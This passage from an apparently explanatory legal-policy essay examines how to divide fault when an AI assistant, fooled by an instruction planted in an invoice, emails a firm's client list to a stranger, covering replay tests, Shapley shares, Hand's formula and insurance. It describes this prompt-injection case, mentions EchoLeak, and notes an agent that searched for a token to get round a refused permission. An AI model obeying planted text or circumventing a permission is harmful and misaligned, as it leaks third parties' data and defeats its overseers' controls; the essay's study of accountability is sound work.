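The White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Members of Congress have proposed both narrowing and expanding liability, but none of the following three proposals is law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The hacking bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would apply to operators of agents as well as developers (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’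 actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act would probably change the developer's position most. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The bill's sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December, but neither chamber has passed it.

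It is unclear whether a rule in those terms would help the firm's clients. They are third parties, and the developer didn't intend its model to send their details to a stranger. But the attacker did intend it, and a leak is less clearly an action "against" the clients than a break-in would be. If Congress wants developers to pay when their models obey strangers, the safer course would be to say so in the bill. Congress would also have to decide whether a developer should pay when the software company failed to label the stranger's text.

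## How can fault be divided in a particular incident?

Suppose several parties in the invoice case fell short. The model was easier to fool than it needed to be, the software company let the assistant send mail without asking, and the firm left the client list on the shared drive. To divide the fault, an investigator first has to establish what happened and which changes would have prevented it, and then ask which of those changes somebody ought to have made.

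### Reconstructing the chain

Ezell and colleagues adapt a method from aviation that treats an accident as the result of a chain of causes. They sort these causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information the agent had at the time) and cognitive errors (flaws in how it noticed, understood, decided or acted). They use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

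In the invoice case, the missing check on recipients is a system factor. The planted line, the broad request and the access to the shared drive are contextual factors. The cognitive error is harder to identify, because the model may have mistaken the line for the manager's words, or recognised it as a stranger's and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which error occurred in EchoLeak, because the public notices left out the logs, the model's reasoning and the details of Microsoft's defences.

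Reading the log is an unreliable way to decide who was at fault. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that the best automated judges picked the right step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark. High test scores can also be misleading. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), always blaming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests, but barely better than chance for failures where a rerun can confirm the decisive step. In the invoice case, the last step is the mail server accepting a message, which is almost no evidence of who was at fault.

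### Changing one thing and running it again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log can't separate a cause from something that merely happened at the same time. An investigator should restore the agent to a point before the failure, change one thing and let it continue. For the invoice, five such tests would be useful:

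| Question | What to change | Records needed | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would another model have refused? | The model | Full prompt, model version, settings | Software company, model developer |
| Would narrower access have stopped it? | The permission to open the list or email strangers | Permissions on that day, tool calls | Firm, software company |
| Would a confirmation step have stopped it? | A pause before sending | Wording of approval requests, past decisions | Software company, firm |
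| Would a different request have stopped it? | The manager's wording | The request and standing instructions | Manager, software company |
| Would a correct label have stopped it? | The tag on the invoice | The prompt with its tags | Software company |

The permission test is the simplest, because ordinary software consistently accepts or refuses the recorded tool call. The replay should continue after a refusal, since an agent may look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token. The investigator also needs a dummy mailbox, or the replay could leak the list again.

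The confirmation test is harder because nobody can recreate the original conditions for the manager. Anyone shown the request during an investigation will know something is wrong with it, so the manager's past decisions on similar requests are better evidence.

To test whether the manager's wording contributed, an investigator could use the method from *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence that reruns an agent's next step with the user's request masked, with the outside text cleaned, and with both changes. If the assistant still tries to send the list when the request is masked, the invoice probably caused the attempt. If it stops only when the invoice is cleaned, the manager's wording made little difference.

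The label test keeps the invoice's words and changes only their apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that moved the same false claims between a model's own thoughts and other roles. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims changed by 23 to 93 percentage points. A missing label could plausibly have had as large an effect in the invoice case.

Chance complicates all these tests. If the model obeys the instructions in this invoice once in 500 attempts, almost every replay will end harmlessly even if nothing has changed. An investigator who removed a permission and ran the test once would probably see no failure and wrongly credit the removal. The remedy is to run the test many times with and without the permission and compare the failure rates.

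The restored agent may also differ from the original in ways that are easy to miss. In a test without a language model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states that looked identical to the originals. Either 9 or 20 of them behaved differently from the live run, depending on how often tools failed at random. This happened because the saved states omitted the random number generator's position. The restored copies all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the error. None of the differences changed the final result, but a court would still want the replay checked against the original log.

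### When every cause looks fully responsible

Suppose the replays show that a more resistant model would have refused, that removing access to the client list would have prevented the leak, and that a check on recipients would have blocked the email. Each change alone is enough to stop the whole leak, so each party looks 100% responsible and the shares add up to 300%. The test results are all correct, because the leak could happen only if none of the three changes had been made.

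Shah divides fault using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and each cause's share is the average difference it makes. With two necessary causes, each makes no difference if it comes first and completes the harm if it comes second, so each gets half. With three, each gets a third. In a simulation where two steps had to fail together, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and gave an irrelevant third step about zero.

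This method measures contribution to the harm, which is only the weakest sense of fault. The manager's request was also necessary for the leak, so the manager would get a share despite doing nothing wrong. The shares also depend on how the investigator counts causes. If the leak also depended on a missing label, and the investigator counts that separately from the missing check on recipients, the software company's share rises from a third to a half.

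A replay can also miss a real cause. If the assistant could have leaked the list through a web link, removing the mail tool might not have prevented the leak, but whoever left both routes open could still be at fault.

### Which precautions were owed?

A change that would have prevented the leak counts against someone only if they should have made it. The best-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker's propeller and sunk with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had left the evening before. Hand reasoned that a precaution is owed if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

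*B* < *P* × *L*.

Under Hand's formula, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He pointed out that the harbour was crowded and the crews were hurrying, and concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

The court also divided the loss according to what the attendant could have prevented. He couldn't have stopped the barge from breaking loose, so his employer bore none of the collision damage. But he could have noticed the leak and called nearby tugs, which had pumps, so his employer bore a third of the damage from the sinking. Similarly, if the firm should have checked its assistant's sent mail on Tuesday, failing to do so makes it partly to blame for files that leaked on Thursday, but not for a list that leaked on Monday.

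Under Hand's formula, several parties can be at fault. Another approach is to look for the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this principle from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, but adds that when several parties can each reduce the risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in doing so. *Delegation Rights* (2026) divides the risks among the parties. For example, the agent's provider is responsible for actions outside the agent's authority, and the account holder is responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings.

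### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the firm's assistant receives 50 planted instructions a year, each with a 0.2% chance of working, and a leak costs the firm and its clients $500,000 in total. The expected loss is

50 × 0.002 × $500,000 = $50,000 a year,

or one leak every ten years on average.

The model developer could halve the attacks' success rate for $200 a year per customer, saving $25,000. The firm could then add a confirmation step costing $8,000 in staff time. If this stopped 90% of the remaining attacks, it would save $22,500. The manager could also read every log for $60,000, which would stop 30% of the attacks still left and save $750. The developer and the firm had a duty to take their precautions because each would cost less than it saved, but the manager had no duty to read every log.

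Now suppose the planted text inflates a payment the assistant is due to make. Everything else stays the same, except that the confirmation step stops only 10% of the remaining attacks, because the manager sees a plausible payment to a real supplier. The step saves $2,500 and costs $8,000, so the firm has no duty to include it.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Saving, leaked list | Saving, inflated payment |
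|---|---|---|---|
| Developer halves the success rate | $200 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Firm adds a confirmation step | $8,000 | $22,500 | $2,500 |
| Manager reads every log | $60,000 | $750 | $7,500 |

(The last saving is higher for the inflated payment because the firm has skipped the confirmation step, leaving more for the logs to catch.)

If the developer didn't take its precaution, only it and the attacker are at fault for the inflated payment. If it did, only the attacker is at fault on these figures, because removing the remaining risk would cost more than bearing it. This conclusion covers only the precautions in the table. If a check against purchase orders cost $3,000 and stopped 80% of the remaining attacks, it would save $20,000, so whoever could have added it would also be at fault.

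The developer can be at fault for the inflated payment without having to pay for it. Halving the attack success rate might have prevented only half of the successful attacks, so a claimant would need further evidence, such as replays in which the improved model resisted the instructions in this particular invoice.

In the leaked-list incident, the developer and the firm may each have skipped a precaution they had a duty to take, and the formula doesn't determine how to split the $500,000 loss between them. The developer is clearly the least-cost avoider, but if it paid the whole amount, the firm would have no financial reason to add a confirmation step that saves $14,500 more than it costs.

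Splitting the loss by effect gives a very different answer. The developer's precaution saves $25,000 if it comes first but only $2,500 if it comes after the confirmation step, an average of $13,750. The confirmation step saves $45,000 if it comes first and $22,500 if it comes second, an average of $33,750. On this basis, the developer would pay about 29% of the loss and the firm 71%. But skipping the developer's $200 precaution seems more careless than skipping the firm's $8,000 one, and a jury might well reverse those shares.

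### How much depends on the guesses?

The 90% is the least reliable figure in the example. The confirmation step is worth its cost only if it stops more than 32% of the remaining attacks. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the step would save $3,400, and the firm wouldn't be obliged to add it, even for the leaked list. In Yan's study of people outside software, participants who decided on every action refused 60% of those that went beyond the request, which would raise the saving to $15,000. Whether the firm should have added the step therefore depends on how clear the confirmation requests are and how many the manager sees in a day.

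A better model also reduces what the firm owes. With the other figures unchanged, the confirmation step stops being worthwhile once the original success rate of attacks on the model falls below about 0.07%.

Nobody knows how many attacks a small firm receives, and the size of a loss is often unclear until clients complain, but an investigator can try a range of plausible figures. The developer's $200 precaution passes the test under almost any assumptions and the manager's log-reading fails under most, so those two conclusions are fairly safe. The result for the confirmation step depends on which figures are used, and nobody could know enough to assign the firm an exact percentage of the fault.

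### Three schemes for dividing responsibility

Three proposals from 2026 avoid putting numbers on everything, but they disagree about who should answer for the invoice.

Yao starts from the log and asks four questions about the harmful step:

- Had a person set an overall goal?
- Was the step connected to that goal as an ordinary means to an end?
- Was it within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
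- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as affecting third parties, without confirmation?

The only difficult question about the leaked list is whether sending it was a means of dealing with a supplier. If so, Yao compares the manager to someone who hires an independent contractor and leaves the methods to them. The manager isn't generally liable for the method, and the developer or deployer that gave the agent such unrestricted power is responsible. If sending the list had nothing to do with the goal, the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. The manager avoids liability on both readings, but the firm could be liable only on the first. A planted instruction doesn't fit either reading well, because a stranger supplied the new goal.

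Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, draw a graph in which points represent people, companies and AI agents, and arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow gets a heavy, moderate or light weight. The weights depend on what goals the designers gave the agent (a stand-in for intent), what harm it could predict (foresight) and how good its safeguards were (care). Fault passes back along the arrows from the agents to people and companies.

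They apply this to a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in 2023, after its software misread a collision and made the car pull over. They focus on Cruise's design choices, partly because other companies had designed their cars to stop after a crash. In the invoice case, the manager's arrow would be light because the request was innocent. The software company's arrow would be heavy if it had left out an affordable check on recipients. The model developer's would be heavy if its own classifier had flagged the invoice and the system had gone ahead anyway. The weights don't add up to 100%, so a court would still have to turn them into shares of fault.

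Burgess holds that each party answers for what it accepts, and he gives the agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility". He also thinks that users who agree to terms and conditions take on responsibility for safe use, except for serious bugs. This would leave the firm with most of the responsibility for the leak, even if it could not see how the software company had assembled the prompt. He allows that negligent policies could change this division.

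| Approach | Leaked client list | Inflated payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula, invented figures | Model developer and firm | Model developer |
| Yao | Whoever gave the agent unrestricted power to send | Whoever let it pay without confirmation |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Mainly the company with the weak safeguards | The same, if a better safeguard was affordable |
| Burgess | Mainly the firm | Mainly the firm |

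The disagreement is clearest in the case of the inflated payment. Yao would require confirmation before any financially material action, although in the example this costs $8,000 and saves $2,500. Yao accepts that approval fatigue may set in, and the requirement does least good when it does. Mukherjee and Chang judge safeguards by Hand's formula, so they could accept that the confirmation wasn't worth its cost.

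Yao's questions are good for finding the step that needs explaining, and Hand's formula is better for judging whether someone should have prevented it. Burgess's scheme shows who could have refused, but it doesn't help much in dividing the loss.

### Missing money

Even if fault is divided fairly, the clients may not recover all their money. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to the software company, 40% to the firm and 10% to the model developer, and the software company is bankrupt. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share, so the clients recover $250,000 of their $500,000. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full amount from the model developer, which would then have to seek repayment from the others.

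Some American courts and statutes instead divide the missing share in proportion to the remaining fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a case in which parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80%. Here, the model developer would pay $100,000 and the firm $400,000. An attacker nobody can find creates the same problem, and it is much larger if the court assigns the attacker most of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability could apply to anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. That would protect victims, but a small firm with a minor share of the fault could have to pay all the damages.

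Insurance can fill part of this gap. Yao notes that insurers have started to sell AI liability products, including one for small businesses that HSB, part of Munich Re, announced in March 2026. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers might have to carry insurance or post a bond. Insurers could also encourage precautions by charging less for agents with good logs and confirmation steps.

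The firm would need to check what its insurance policy excludes. The policy might exclude AI errors, cover only break-ins, or require safeguards that the firm had switched off. The invoice leak could easily fall outside a policy for break-ins, because the assistant used the firm's own credentials. If the insurer refused the claim, the firm might be unable to pay its share, though the refusal wouldn't change who was at fault.

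### Missing logs

Suppliers may delete logs before anyone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers have nothing stored. If a client discovers the leak after two months, the firm may still have the sent email, but the prompt may be gone, and nobody could then rerun it with another model or a different label. The firm should therefore ask its suppliers to preserve their records as soon as it suspects a leak.

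Yao would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging and failed to keep proper records. This is sensible because the company most likely to be liable often holds the best evidence. It would be unfair, though, if the firm had asked the software company to store nothing to protect its clients' privacy. Even then, the software company could have recorded which tools the assistant called, when it called them and whether anyone approved, without storing any of the clients' mail.
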